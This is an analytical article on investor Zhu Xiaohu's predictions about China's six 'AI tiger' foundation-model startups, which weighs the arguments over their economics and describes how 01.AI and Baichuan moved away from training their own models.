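# Zhu Xiaohu's predictions about China's "AI tigers"

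## Who Zhu Xiaohu is and what he forecast, 2023 to 2026

Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu in English) is a Chinese venture capitalist and the managing partner of GSR Ventures. Since 2023 he has argued publicly that Chinese startups should not build their own large AI models, and that those doing so would not last as independent companies. His remarks mainly concern six startups that the Chinese press calls the "AI tigers", "six little tigers" or "six little dragons": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. People who quote him often conflate three questions: whether these companies would stop training large models, whether they would stay independent, and whether they would make money. He has not answered all three, and in some statements he answers none of them.

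Zhu had worked in investment for 19 years by 2026 and made his name in the mobile internet era. Shen's *Chinese venture capital veteran Allen Zhu questions humanoid robots commercial value* highlights his early backing of the ride-hailing company Didi and of Xiaohongshu, the social app known abroad as RedNote. He also invested early in Ele.me, a food-delivery service. His first investments in Ele.me and Xiaohongshu were only $250,000 each, according to DoNews' *朱啸虎错在哪儿？* ("Where did Zhu Xiaohu go wrong?", 2026), a retrospective by the Chinese outlet Zimubang. He backed Didi after its founder, Cheng Wei, told him that 20,000 rides a day would make the business profitable. Zhu usually invested a small sum to test whether people wanted a product and would pay for it, then decided whether to put in more. He hoped to test AI products in the same way, for a million or two yuan each.

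### The six companies and the terms of the argument

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that developers can build many different products on. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of making one, in which the model learns from a vast body of text or other data. A company can stop pretraining the largest models and still train smaller ones, or adapt models that others have released. Many model makers earn their money through an API, which connects customers' software to the model, and customers pay by usage. An application company sells a finished product built on its own model or someone else's.

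An exit is when investors turn their stake into money, usually through a stock market listing or a sale of the company. "Independent" means that no larger technology company owns or controls the business. A company can have minority investors and still be independent, and the tigers had many such investors. China Policy's *VCs form consortia to hedge risks in AI investments* lists both Alibaba and Tencent as investors in Baichuan, MiniMax and Zhipu.

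The six companies are:

- Zhipu, which has its roots in Tsinghua University, sells mainly to businesses and joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, as Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *智谱股价剧烈波动，市场质疑其基本面与护城河* (2026) recounts.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company under its founder Yan Junjie, which has also listed its shares.
- Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, which Yang Zhilin, a graduate of Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, founded in 2023.
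- StepFun, a Shanghai company that Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, started in 2023.
- Baichuan, the 2023 venture of Wang Xiaochuan, who had earlier founded the search company Sogou.
- 01.AI, also from 2023, whose chief executive is Kai-Fu Lee. He still held that post, and the chair of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, in February 2026, when he took part in the broadcast discussion behind Lee (2026), in *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE*.

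### 2023: ChatGPT and the quarrel with Fu Sheng

Zhu makes his case in interviews, at conferences and on the messaging service WeChat. Several of his most quoted lines appear as fragments in later articles by other writers. The DoNews retrospective, from September 2026, after Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public, collects most of these lines but doesn't give the occasion or original source for some of them.

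Zhu's earliest remark is from March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out, when he told an audience that ChatGPT was too powerful and that this was bad for startups. The press turned this into a headline in which he called ChatGPT "very unfriendly" to startups and urged everyone to drop their "fantasies" of raising money for the next two or three years. People remember the headline version, which is also the only one with a time frame, one that would have ended by March 2026. DoNews presents that wording as the media's summary, so it is poor evidence that Zhu forecast how long a funding drought would last.

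Three months later Fu Sheng, chief executive of the software company Cheetah Mobile, reposted a report of the remark. He wrote that half of Silicon Valley's startups had begun building around ChatGPT, yet Chinese investors could still be so fearless in their ignorance. As the two men continued arguing in their WeChat feeds, Zhu saw little future for startups that made general-purpose models, while Fu thought he was underrating the opportunity. Zhu later posted a warning not to put blind faith in general-purpose models. In the same post, he described himself as the early-stage investor who had done the most deals in China in industry-specific AI-generated content. The exchange included no dated forecast, but it established Zhu's position publicly while founders were setting up Baichuan, StepFun, Moonshot and 01.AI.

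### 2024: five years, or a sale

By early 2024, China had more than 200 home-grown large language models on the market. Zhu told Tencent News that he had not invested in any mainland company focused on such models during 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI* reported the interview in English. "I believe in applications and those that can commercialise immediately," he said. He attributed other funds' decisions to back several model developers at once to a "fear of missing out". He called Wang Xiaochuan and Yang Zhilin "excellent technologists" but said neither had made clear to him how their businesses would make money.

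That shows he acted on his opinion, but none of it is a forecast. DoNews adds that he broke off a conversation with Wang because he could not see how he would exit an investment in a model company. Zhu had also known Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, for years, but did not pursue an investment in Wang's model startup, Guangnian Zhiwai ("Light Years Beyond").

Zhu also said to wait a year and see how many of these companies are still around. DoNews quotes the remark without saying when or where he made it, so the quotation alone doesn't show when the year ended. If he made it in 2024, like the remarks quoted beside it, the year ended in 2025. Even then, it is a rhetorical question that doesn't say how many companies would survive, and "still around" could mean anything from solvent to still competing at the front of the field.

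Zhu's most clearly testable forecast came in 2024, when he said there would be no independent large-model companies in five years. A report from that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which the brokerage Moomoo carried in English, says he had earlier told this to Sina Technology and other media. DoNews also dates the remark to 2024. Accounts differ about the occasion, and both reports relay the remark without the surrounding conversation, which would show how he qualified it. Still, a report from within months of the remark is better evidence than a quotation that surfaces two years later. If he made the forecast in 2024 before the conference, the five years end between January and early July 2029.

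Zhu's sentence, as quoted, names no country, but the setting suggests he meant Chinese companies. If so, a single independent Chinese model maker in the summer of 2029 would refute it. A stock exchange listing would not fulfil the prediction, since a listed company can be as independent as a private one, and neither would a drop in the number of companies. Yan Junjie, who was running MiniMax, one of the tigers, also expected most of the field to disappear, and disagreed with Zhu only about whether any independent company would be left. He said at the same conference that only five large-model companies would remain in the world, and that he did not know how many of them would be Chinese. He thought the established internet companies might end up with as much as nine tenths of the AI market, leaving the rest to startups.

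Also in 2024, by DoNews' dating, Zhu said that the best outcome for the six was to sell themselves to a big technology company. DoNews' later retelling is the only source for this forecast, which has no deadline. A plainly better outcome for even one of the six, most obviously a successful listing, would count against it. The remark also helps explain the five-year forecast, because a company can lose its independence without failing. Its owners may sell to a buyer that gives its researchers more computing power than they ever had. Both 2024 forecasts are about who would own the companies, and either could come true while all six teams kept training models.

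### 2025: advice against training models

In March 2025 Zhu spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025) reports that he criticised startups for trying to train their own foundation models, which he called a waste of resources, and advised them to use open-source models such as DeepSeek's. Developers of open-source models publish them for others to run and adapt. The article paraphrases his remarks on training, so his exact words are uncertain, but it was published at the time.

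Zhu told the same audience that AI applications have "no inherent moat" against competitors, and that companies had to build their defences elsewhere, for instance in specialised data, their own hardware or a close fit with a customer's daily work. But he claimed that many Chinese application startups had seen revenue rise by more than 10% a week or 20% a month over the previous half year.

Of the statements described here, Zhu's Zhongguancun remarks come closest to a forecast about pretraining, but they are advice. He told startups that they should not train foundation models, but he did not say that the six would stop, or by when. A prediction that the tigers would abandon pretraining can only be inferred from this advice, perhaps with the help of 01.AI's later change of course. The inference has some basis, since someone who calls an activity wasteful may well expect sensible people to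 give it up. But the evidence that he predicted this is much weaker than the evidence that he made the separate claim about independence.

### 2026: the last year of the story

Early in 2026, Zhu said that investors had valued AI companies on a narrative in 2025 but would begin to value them on fundamentals in 2026 and ask what return the spending brought. The journalist Rao Fuying asked him about this forecast at the start of September, in an interview that Tencent News published on 15 September (饶富英, 2026, *对话朱啸虎*, "A conversation with Zhu Xiaohu"). Zhu answered that the shift was increasingly visible. He said that the year before, merely announcing higher capital spending had made a technology company's shares jump, whereas now the same announcement pushed them down.

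The interview opens with his newest forecast, that this year "may be the last year for foundation models" and next year "will need a new story". According to DoNews's account of the interview, Zhu was thinking of how fresh the subject would seem to public-market investors. Once Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, and the Chinese model companies had all listed, the story would be more or less told. The forecast could therefore hold even if a model company grew throughout 2027, provided that investors had moved on to something else.

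Other parts of the conversation with Rao support the narrow reading. Zhu said that he saw a bubble only in particular companies, not in the AI industry as a whole, and that AI was now coming into large-scale use. He thought selling access to models through an API could remain a big business even at thin margins. He also said Chinese developers were catching up with new American models within two or three months at a hundredth or a fiftieth of the cost. He described this as a lasting Chinese advantage, which would require some companies to keep training those models. He expected a boom in applications in 2027.

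One of his two conditions was soon partly met. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and ended its first day worth more than $1.27 trillion, according to *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* on TMTPost's Chinese site (钛媒体). Some of the Chinese companies had yet to list. The forecast can be tested during 2027, though he said only what "may" happen.

Judging by humanoid robots, his record on this kind of timing is mixed. In March 2025 he announced that GSR was leaving several early investments in that field because he could not find paying customers. He said it is usually time to get out when a market has no clear route to revenue but everyone agrees that it will have one. Chinese companies that build AI into robots and other machines still raised more than 90 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to DoNews, and Zhu conceded to Rao that he had left "a bit early" and that the bubble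 was larger than he had expected. He may yet prove right about the robot makers' customers, but he misjudged how long other investors would keep funding the companies without them. His 2026 forecast about foundation models is also about how long investors will keep funding companies.

### The exception he made for DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in July 2023, is not one of the six AI tigers. Its models impressed Zhu at the start of 2025, and he said DeepSeek was close to making him believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across the whole range of mental work. In March 2025, he told Tencent News that he would "definitely" invest if DeepSeek opened to investors, whatever the price.

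The two positions are partly consistent. If one Chinese developer gives away an excellent model, other startups have less reason to pay to build their own, as Zhu told them. But the offer also conceded part of his earlier argument. He had declined to back model companies because he could see neither revenue nor an exit, and in early 2025 DeepSeek had shown investors no clearer path to either. It had shown outstanding technology, but Zhu had already acknowledged that Wang and Yang had that when he turned them down.

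DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, and GSR was not among the investors. Jiemian News' (界面新闻) *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) puts the total at more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital put in roughly 3 billion each, and two smaller investors 1.5 billion each.

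Jiemian values the company at more than $50 billion after the round (about 338 billion yuan), while DoNews gives 400 billion yuan (about $59 billion at the same exchange rate). "More than $50 billion" is the safer statement because it is consistent with both reports.

Asked about it later, Zhu said that the valuation was beyond GSR's range and that the deal had no meaning for the firm. The smallest contribution in Jiemian's list was 1.5 billion yuan (about $220 million), nearly 900 times what he first put into Xiaohongshu. Zhu had really changed his mind about DeepSeek and had promised to pay any price, but he never invested. By the time there was a price, it was too high for a fund built on small early investments.

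### What Zhu stood to gain

Zhu invests in application companies, whose costs fall when other laboratories offer cheap models. When he urges founders to stop training models and build products, he is recommending the kind of company he invests in. He also had a direct link to Moonshot, one of the tigers, through its founder, Yang Zhilin. GSR was a shareholder in Yang's earlier company, Recurrent AI, but did not invest in Moonshot when Yang founded it. At Zhongguancun in 2025, Zhu cited Recurrent, which TMTPost calls "Circular Intelligence", as an example of a company earning money from AI for businesses.

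Zhu's forecasts can be sincere despite these interests. He knew several founders of model companies in 2023 and could have invested in those companies, but did not. However, because he had publicly stayed out of the field, he had a reason to keep doubting it, and by the time he made each later forecast, his reputation already depended on the earlier ones.

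## The case against and the case for startups that make foundation models

Zhu questioned the value of model startups while he was turning down their founders, and he gave most of his figures in the September 2026 conversation with Rao Fuying. Together, his statements form an argument that starts with the price of the first investment and ends with large companies holding the customers.

### From the first investment to the last customer

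DoNews quotes Zhu as summing up the model startups with the phrase "No use case, no data." He asked what value they had and complained that they were expensive from the start. A food-delivery startup has customers as soon as it delivers meals, and it collects order data that its rivals lack, while a new model company has researchers and a large computing bill. The model company's first investors pay a price that already assumes some success, so they need a later buyer to pay much more, and Zhu could not see who that buyer would be.

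In his view, even a company that built an excellent model would not keep its lead. He told Rao that an American laboratory may spend $500 million to $1 billion on training a new model. Chinese followers could catch up in two or three months, he estimated, for as little as 1% of that ($5 million to $10 million). Followers can copy the approach that worked without paying for the leader's failed attempts.

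Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads AI research at Tencent, made a similar point about speed at a Beijing summit on 10 January 2026. He said that pretraining is hard, but that once somebody has shown that something can be done, Chinese teams can basically work it out within months, according to the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

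Zhu's cost figure is less reliable. According to Liu Shuyu (刘舒雨, 2026) in *中国最敢烧钱的4个男人，开始正面交锋*, DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 model at about $5.58 million, which falls within Zhu's range. But that covers only processor time, at an assumed $2 an hour, and a company must also pay for staff and failed experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was less optimistic about catching up when he met investors in 2026. According to a transcript of that meeting, which neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed, he put China's lag behind the United States at six months to two years, with about a twentieth of the computing power.

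Zhu said a company that sells its model through an API can lose all its customers overnight if a rival offers the same quality at 10% or even 5% of the price. He therefore expects gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) to fall from 60% or 70%, the level he attributes to Anthropic, to 10% or 20%, the level of a water or electricity company.

The rival can sustain such a low price only if its model is cheap to run as well as to train. Suppose the leader charges $100 and keeps $60 to $70, so serving the customer costs it $30 to $40. A rival that charges $5 to $10 for the same work and earns a utility's margin can spend only $4 to $9 on it, so it must run its model for 10% to 30% of the leader's cost.

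Such gaps may exist, since Liang told the investors that Alibaba or Tencent would probably pay several times as much as DeepSeek to run DeepSeek's models. But a company with that advantage need not accept a utility's margin. Liang said DeepSeek set its API prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold return. He thought the multiple might fall to four or three but no further, in which case hardware would take at most about a third of revenue. After electricity and other running costs, the margin could still be well above Zhu's 10% or 20%.

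Zhu expects that once models are equally good, the old advantages of internet companies will decide the winner: owning the place where users start, finding new customers cheaply and holding users' past data. His example is office agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step work such as preparing a report. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba own the workplace messaging services WeCom, Feishu and DingTalk, which already hold companies' staff structures, old conversations and documents. He argued that nobody will abandon all that for a startup's agent, so startups can only build specialised tools on one of the three platforms. GSR bought Tencent's agent, WorkBuddy, partly because it already used WeCom. His reasoning about switching is plausible, but Tencent's news service published the interview, and much of it praises WorkBuddy.

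### What a small cheque can test

Zhu's argument follows from his habit of testing demand with small investments. In September 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that user retention mattered most in judging an AI startup, because many people pay for a new product in the first month and stop in the second. Liu Jia (2025), in *User Loyalty Is Key for AI Startups to Win Investors*, reports that Zhu preferred "boring" tools, such as those that take meeting minutes. His investments stayed small even in robotics. DoNews lists 600,000 yuan for 0.3% of one company and 3.2 million yuan for 1.62% of another, which valued each at about 200 million yuan.

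The method suits ride-hailing because smartphones and digital maps already exist, so most of the uncertainty is about demand, which a small trial can measure. A startup can sign up drivers in one city, count the rides and compare the total with the number it needs to make a profit. The investor loses little if the passengers don't come, and if they do, he can put in more while the company is still fairly cheap.

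A company building a foundation model must spend heavily before it has users whose loyalty an investor can measure. The two million yuan at the top of Zhu's usual range is about $295,000. That is roughly the cost of the extra computing that turned DeepSeek's existing V3 model into its reasoning model R1, which was $294,000 and did not include building V3. DoNews mainly criticizes Zhu on the grounds that research takes a long time, and the chance to invest at a low price may pass before demand becomes visible. His experience with DeepSeek fits that description. Following his rule would still keep a small fund from staking too much on one laboratory, but the fund would also reject nearly every laboratory at the only stage when it could afford to invest.

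### Replies from founders and investors

In the 2023 quarrel, Fu Sheng complained that Zhu had missed the business potential ChatGPT could unlock, according to Jiang's *Amid China's AI investment fever*. The Silicon Valley startups Fu cited are good evidence of an opening for AI companies. But a company building around ChatGPT is usually an application company, the kind Zhu was already backing, so their example doesn't show that a startup should train its own model.

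Conditions in China gave Fu's side a better argument. Jiang notes that Chinese content rules made ChatGPT and Google's Bard unlikely to reach the country, so a local company would not have to beat OpenAI at home. It would still have to beat other Chinese companies, and by May 2023 China already had at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters, the numerical settings a model learns in training. That same month Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, called model-making "a game destined for the few" and described startups changing direction or retreating as big companies arrived.

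The founders of the model companies base their case on the technology. At the January 2026 summit, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot rejected the comparison with utilities. He argued that intelligence is not like electricity because tokens (the small units of text that models produce and API customers pay for) from different models are not interchangeable. If he is right, a customer who switches to a cheaper supplier gets a different product.

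Yang also said Moonshot had adopted a training method that got about twice as much out of each token of training text, and had designed a new architecture that ran six to ten times faster. A company that only rents another firm's model can't make either change. These gains also bear on Zhu's argument about price, since a laboratory that can cut its own costs has a better chance of surviving a price war.

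Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, told the same audience that AGI needs long-term investment and offers no quick wins. In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, his laboratory had stopped two successful lines of research to concentrate on large models. As an example of what control over training allows, he described Zhipu's response when users found that its GLM-4.5 model could not build a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. His team collected many programming environments and trained the model further on tasks whose results a computer could check. But developers can give someone else's open model this kind of further training, so the example is a much stronger argument for having a research team than for pretraining from scratch.

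Tang's plans for new architectures and for models that keep learning make a stronger case, because a company may have to build such models from scratch. Yang's deepest reason was non-commercial. He said that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Investors cannot tell from either founder's ambitions when they will get their money back.

Zhu attributed bets on several model companies to fear of missing out, but spreading money is also a standard venture strategy in a field where most companies will fail. An investor who puts equal sums into six companies gets all the money back if five fail and the sixth returns six times its stake. The investor needs one large success but doesn't have to predict which company it will be. The strategy does require investing early, before the price reflects expected success.

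Some investors judged AI founders on how they would make money and beat the big technology companies. In response, David Liu, founding partner of the private equity firm Capital O, defended a looser standard. Investing in advanced technology takes "an open mind and belief in the technology", he said, according to the South China Morning Post. But belief is a weak guide to choosing among laboratories, and Liu gave no way to tell when it is misplaced.

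### Where Zhu's argument works against him

If matching the leader takes only a few months and a small fraction of the cost, a startup can do it. Zhu told Rao that latecomers have the advantage throughout technology, and that lasting matters more than starting early. By that reasoning, the American labs that pay for the discoveries are most at risk, and Chinese startups are among the beneficiaries. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading closed American models on some benchmarks and passed them on others, according to 硅谷101 (Silicon Valley 101) on TMTPost.

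Zhu could answer that every other Chinese developer can follow too, including companies with far more money, and that developers who give their models away leave the others with little they can charge for. This would support his argument against expecting large profits, but it doesn't show that a frugal startup must fail.

His praise of applications raises a similar difficulty. He told Rao that applications had no barriers and that speed and execution would separate the winners, much as he had said at Zhongguancun in 2025. An application company can therefore also lose its customers to a cheaper copy. The remaining difference is that a failed model company costs its backers far more than a failed application, which may cost its first investor a million yuan. This is a sound reason for a small fund to prefer applications, but a weaker reason to think that model companies cannot last.

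Zhu expects consumer applications to do better, because consumers care less about price and the biggest winners of earlier internet eras sold to them. But some model companies sell to consumers too. MiniMax took about two thirds of its 2025 revenue from products such as its video generator and its chat characters, and Moonshot sells memberships. Zhipu earned nearly three quarters of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, where switching is harder. The warning about losing API customers overnight therefore applied to only part of what these companies sold. Zhang Yang, an analyst whom Liu Shuyu interviewed, expects them all to end up mainly selling tokens, in which case the warning would apply to more of their business.

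Zhang also thinks data from applications may determine whose next model is best. A developer can learn from how programmers correct a model's code, or from where a long task goes wrong. A startup with a popular product would then have the use case and the data that Zhu thought these startups lacked in 2023. Large companies can gather such data too, usually from more people.

### Liang Wenfeng's partial agreement

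Zhu has some support from Liang, who heads the model company DeepSeek. Liang told its investors that too many Chinese companies were making foundation models and that their number was certain to shrink. The transcript began circulating on 22 July 2026, and 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) listed the remark among its main points the next day. Liang probably spoke some weeks earlier, since he mentioned a model release that he expected at the end of June.

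Zhu said the United States had perhaps three companies making foundation models, while China spread its scarce computing power over many that were all doing the same work. He thought companies insisted on making their own models because they expected very high profits, and that some would stop when the profits failed to appear. He said three or four competitors, perhaps two large and two small, would be enough for a price war.

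Liang agreed with Zhu that no model company would take most of the industry's profits. But his count allows for two small companies, and he said that even if the technology stopped improving, selling API access might be enough to support a listed company. Liang had an interest in saying so, since he was speaking to his own investors and DeepSeek would presumably be one of the survivors. Still, a founder raising money gains little by telling investors that profits in his industry will be modest, so that claim is more persuasive.

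### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about whether a better model stays scarce long enough to earn back its cost. In the summer of 2026 the market's attention moved from MiniMax to Zhipu and then to Moonshot in under two months, which supports Zhu's view. Liang also expected the lasting differences between companies to be cost, timing and user experience. But the high margins that Zhu attributes to Anthropic mean that customers were still paying extra for quality. Tang suspected that the gap with America might even be widening, because the best American models are mostly closed. Yao's confidence in fast followers also applied only to methods already shown to work, and nobody had yet shown one for models that keep learning after their training ends.

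The two sides also differ on whether revenue can outgrow the cost of training. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and spent $253 million on research and development. At a gross margin of 65%, it would need about $390 million in revenue to cover that spending, roughly five times what it had. At 15%, in the middle of Zhu's range, it would need nearly $1.7 billion, more than 21 times what it had. Both estimates leave out marketing and assume that research costs don't rise, which is unlikely. Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent 50 billion yuan, almost all of its funding round. He thought annual recurring revenue of about $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research.

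Until their revenue covers their costs, the companies depend on investors, and the two sides disagree about how patient those investors will be. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) counts 1,408 deals in 2021, 917 in 2024 and just over 1,000 in 2025, and describes a market that has settled at a lower level while American funding keeps growing. Some companies could still raise large sums after the market for new listings reopened. In KrASIA's *Qiming's Alex Zhou on staying half a step ahead*, Zhou, of Qiming Venture Partners, said that scarcity and enthusiasm could lift AI valuations but that only revenue and commercial use could sustain them. Kai-Fu Lee had already warned in March 2024 of a "reckoning" for unprofitable AI companies (Fortune, 2024). Zhu expects investors to want a new story in 2027, when a company with MiniMax's 2025 figures could still be years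 from being able to pay for its own research.

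## The two that changed course, 01.AI and Baichuan

Late in 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported that two of the six tigers had cut back their pretraining teams and turned to applications. The article, which KrASIA published in English, did not name the companies but described them. One earned most of its 2024 revenue from an AI productivity tool sold overseas, and the other had begun by selling to Chinese businesses and released consumer apps in the middle of the year. These descriptions are not enough to identify the companies. 01.AI sold an AI productivity tool overseas, but Kai-Fu Lee later said that overseas consumer products brought in only 20% to 30% of its revenue that year. Zhipu and Baichuan had both started with business customers and launched consumer apps.

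36Kr gave mostly financial reasons. Training took at least 70% of the companies' computing budgets, and valuations of around 20 billion yuan made the next funding round hard to raise. Free models were also pushing prices down. After Llama 2 came out in 2023, one customer cut its offer to one of the tigers to a tenth of the original price. Guangmi Li, who runs Shixiang Tech, predicted that 80% of companies would give up pretraining.

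A company that "gives up on models" may have done any of four things:

- It stopped frontier pretraining, and trains only smaller models.
- It stopped all pretraining, and starts from models that others have pretrained, even if it trains them further.
- It became an application company, and lives on finished products.
- A larger company absorbed it.

More than one of these can be true of the same company.

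### 01.AI before the change

Lee founded 01.AI in the spring of 2023. Within eight months, investors valued it at more than $1 billion in a funding round led by Alibaba Cloud. The company became known for Yi, a family of open-source models. In May 2024 it launched Wanzhi, a free assistant for spreadsheets, documents and slides, which Fortune (2024) compared to Microsoft's Office Copilot. According to a report reposted on Wenxuecity, its closed model Yi-Large came seventh that month on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between answers from unnamed models. Lee also announced that 01.AI had begun training a much larger successor, Yi-XLarge, with a trillion parameters.

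01.AI dropped Yi-XLarge almost immediately. In January 2025 Lee told the business outlet LatePost that he had made the decision between May and June 2024, after seeing that Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap. Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025) carries the interview in English. By then Lee had to explain the company's retreat, so he had a reason to claim early foresight, but the company's next release is consistent with his account. Yi-Lightning, released in October 2024, ran several times faster than Yi-Large and was priced at a thirtieth of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

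### January 2025: the rumoured sale to Alibaba

On the evening of 6 January 2025, a rumour spread that 01.AI was selling its pretraining team and computing resources to Alibaba Cloud. The financial outlet Yicai then reported that the two sides had agreed a price for the team. Lee denied the sale on WeChat that night, and the company officially denied it in the early hours. According to a Jiemian News report reposted by 扬帆创投, some of the staff had simply changed employers.

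Lee gave 36Kr his own account the next day, published in English as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud had set up a joint laboratory for industrial models, with Alibaba training the very large ones. The pretraining and infrastructure teams had learned of their reassignment in mid-December. By the end of that month, Tongyi, Alibaba's model division, had made offers to pretraining staff, and Alibaba Cloud took in the infrastructure team. Lee told LatePost that those who joined the laboratory would become Alibaba employees. LatePost reported that this group included most of the two teams.

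He denied that 01.AI had sold its chips, since it rented computing power and owned none. He also said he had not sought a buyer, but that a company owes it to its investors to consider a sale if that is the best outcome. When LatePost asked whether Alibaba had paid anything for the staff, he declined to give details and said only that it was not an acquisition of company assets.

Lee confirmed that 01.AI would train no model larger than Yi-Lightning. It would keep a small training team, make fast and cheap models, and sell mainly to businesses in industries such as gaming, energy and finance. He had not abandoned pretraining altogether at that point, contrary to many headlines. "We will still do pre-training," he told LatePost, and he mentioned that a second version of Yi-Lightning was already in progress.

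Jiemian's report also quotes its own interview with Zhu, in which he gave his opinion that the tigers' best outcome was a sale to a big company. That puts the remark in print about twenty months before the DoNews retrospective. Zhu added that a startup would struggle to prove it had anything a big company lacked, especially technical talent. Something close to this happened when Alibaba, which already had a strong model team, hired 01.AI's researchers without buying the company.

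### Lee's reasons

Lee's main reason was the cost of very large models. He told LatePost that a cluster of 5,000 to 10,000 chips would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, and that Chinese startups faced limits on chips and raised far less money than American ones. 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, so such a cluster would have cost roughly 14 to 21 times that amount.

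Lee also thought the returns from scaling were shrinking. The "scaling law" is the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, but he said that going from 100,000 chips to a million might yield only the value of 300,000. Very large models were still useful as "teachers", which label data or generate text for training smaller models. He thought only a big company could afford one, which is why 01.AI set up the laboratory with Alibaba.

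Sales had disappointed too. Jiemian calculated that overseas tools such as PopAi brought in about 30 million yuan in 2024, though the company had said in May that it expected more than 100 million a year from them. An investor told Jiemian that some of the tigers had enough cash for two or three years and others for a little over one. Lee therefore had several reasons to change course besides his doubts about scaling, which were the easiest reason to give publicly. In June 2026 he told 虎嗅网 that foundation models were a war of resources, and that he had asked himself how much money it would take to come first and what the chances of success were.

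### What 01.AI's products run on now

In January 2025 Lee had said that a company should not cling to pretraining once its results no longer beat open-source models. He thought Yi-Lightning still beat them. By 20 March he was telling Bloomberg that 01.AI had adopted DeepSeek's models. In 01.AI's write-up of the interview, he likens DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows and his company's platform to the rest of the operating system. That November, according to a Chinese account of another Bloomberg interview, he said 01.AI used continued training and fine-tuning to adapt leading open-source models. Continued training means feeding more text, often from one industry, into a model that somebody else has pretrained. It is technically similar to pretraining but skips the most expensive part.

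TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that 01.AI now customises models for its clients, using DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and GLM, which is made by Zhipu, another of the six tigers. 01.AI has also left the API business. It stopped taking new users on 10 August 2026 and ended API calls on 3 September, 凤凰网科技 reported.

01.AI instead sells software for running a company. Its Wance platform links a client's data, business processes and reporting lines, and uses several AI agents to work on them together. One product, Boss AI, is for chief executives, and others are for sales staff and investors. 01.AI also released Wanzhi 2.5 (万智), a multi-agent system for businesses. It is separate from the old consumer assistant Wanzhi (万知), whose name is written differently in Chinese. In a February 2026 broadcast, Lee called 2026 the first year of multi-agent deployment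 in companies.

On 28 October 2026, 01.AI signed an agreement with the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district. Local state investors will put hundreds of millions of yuan into the company, which will move its headquarters there from Beijing. Lee plans a Hong Kong listing in 2027. In January 2025 he had promised that revenue would multiply several times that year. Audited revenue for 2025 was 250 million yuan, about two and a half times the 2024 figure, on orders of 500 million, according to 虎嗅网's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026). Orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026, but they become revenue only as the company delivers the work, and in 2025 revenue was only half the value of orders.

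On the scale above, 01.AI has clearly stopped frontier pretraining, as Lee himself has said, and it is also an application company. Whether it has stopped all pretraining is harder to establish. The same 虎嗅网 commentary states that it no longer has its own base model, and *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a business that fine-tunes other developers' models. But *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (张, 2026) still refers to "self-developed" models, and 智东西 (Zhidongxi, a technology outlet) reports that the company is helping Kazakhstan develop a Kazakh-language model, AlemLLM, without saying what that model started from. TechNode and 张 name only other developers' models when they describe what the company offers its clients. 01.AI has probably stopped pretraining from scratch, most likely during 2025, but it has not plainly announced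 this.

Alibaba took most of the 01.AI staff who could train a large model, which matters a great deal for the first two grades. But it did not absorb the company, which Lee still runs and is raising money for elsewhere. The Hangzhou investors are public bodies, so their stake doesn't end 01.AI's independence in the sense relevant to Zhu's forecast either.

### Baichuan's turn to medicine

Baichuan's change is less well documented. 虎嗅网's *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (2026), a commentary mostly about Lee, says Wang Xiaochuan gave up general-purpose models for medicine after DeepSeek swept the market. It also says Wang had spoken publicly of medical applications in 2024. Jiemian described Baichuan as an early mover into medicine in January 2025, before DeepSeek's success had much time to change anyone's plans. DeepSeek may have hastened or completed the change, but it can't have been the original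 cause.

In 2026 Baichuan released a medical model, Baichuan-M4, and an AI family-doctor product. 凌霄, a technology investor, gives the best account of the company's current work in *AI六小虎的分水岭* (2026). He disputes the claim that Baichuan and 01.AI simply gave up on general models. He writes that Baichuan still develops models but puts most of its resources into medicine, where hospitals pay for more reliable help with decisions and don't care how many parameters a model has.

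He does not say whether Baichuan pretrained M4 from scratch or started from someone else's open model, and the second grade depends on which it did. A medical company could reasonably do either, since continued training on an existing model would be cheaper, but a team that had already built general models would have the skills to start from scratch. There is not yet good reason to say that Baichuan has stopped all pretraining.

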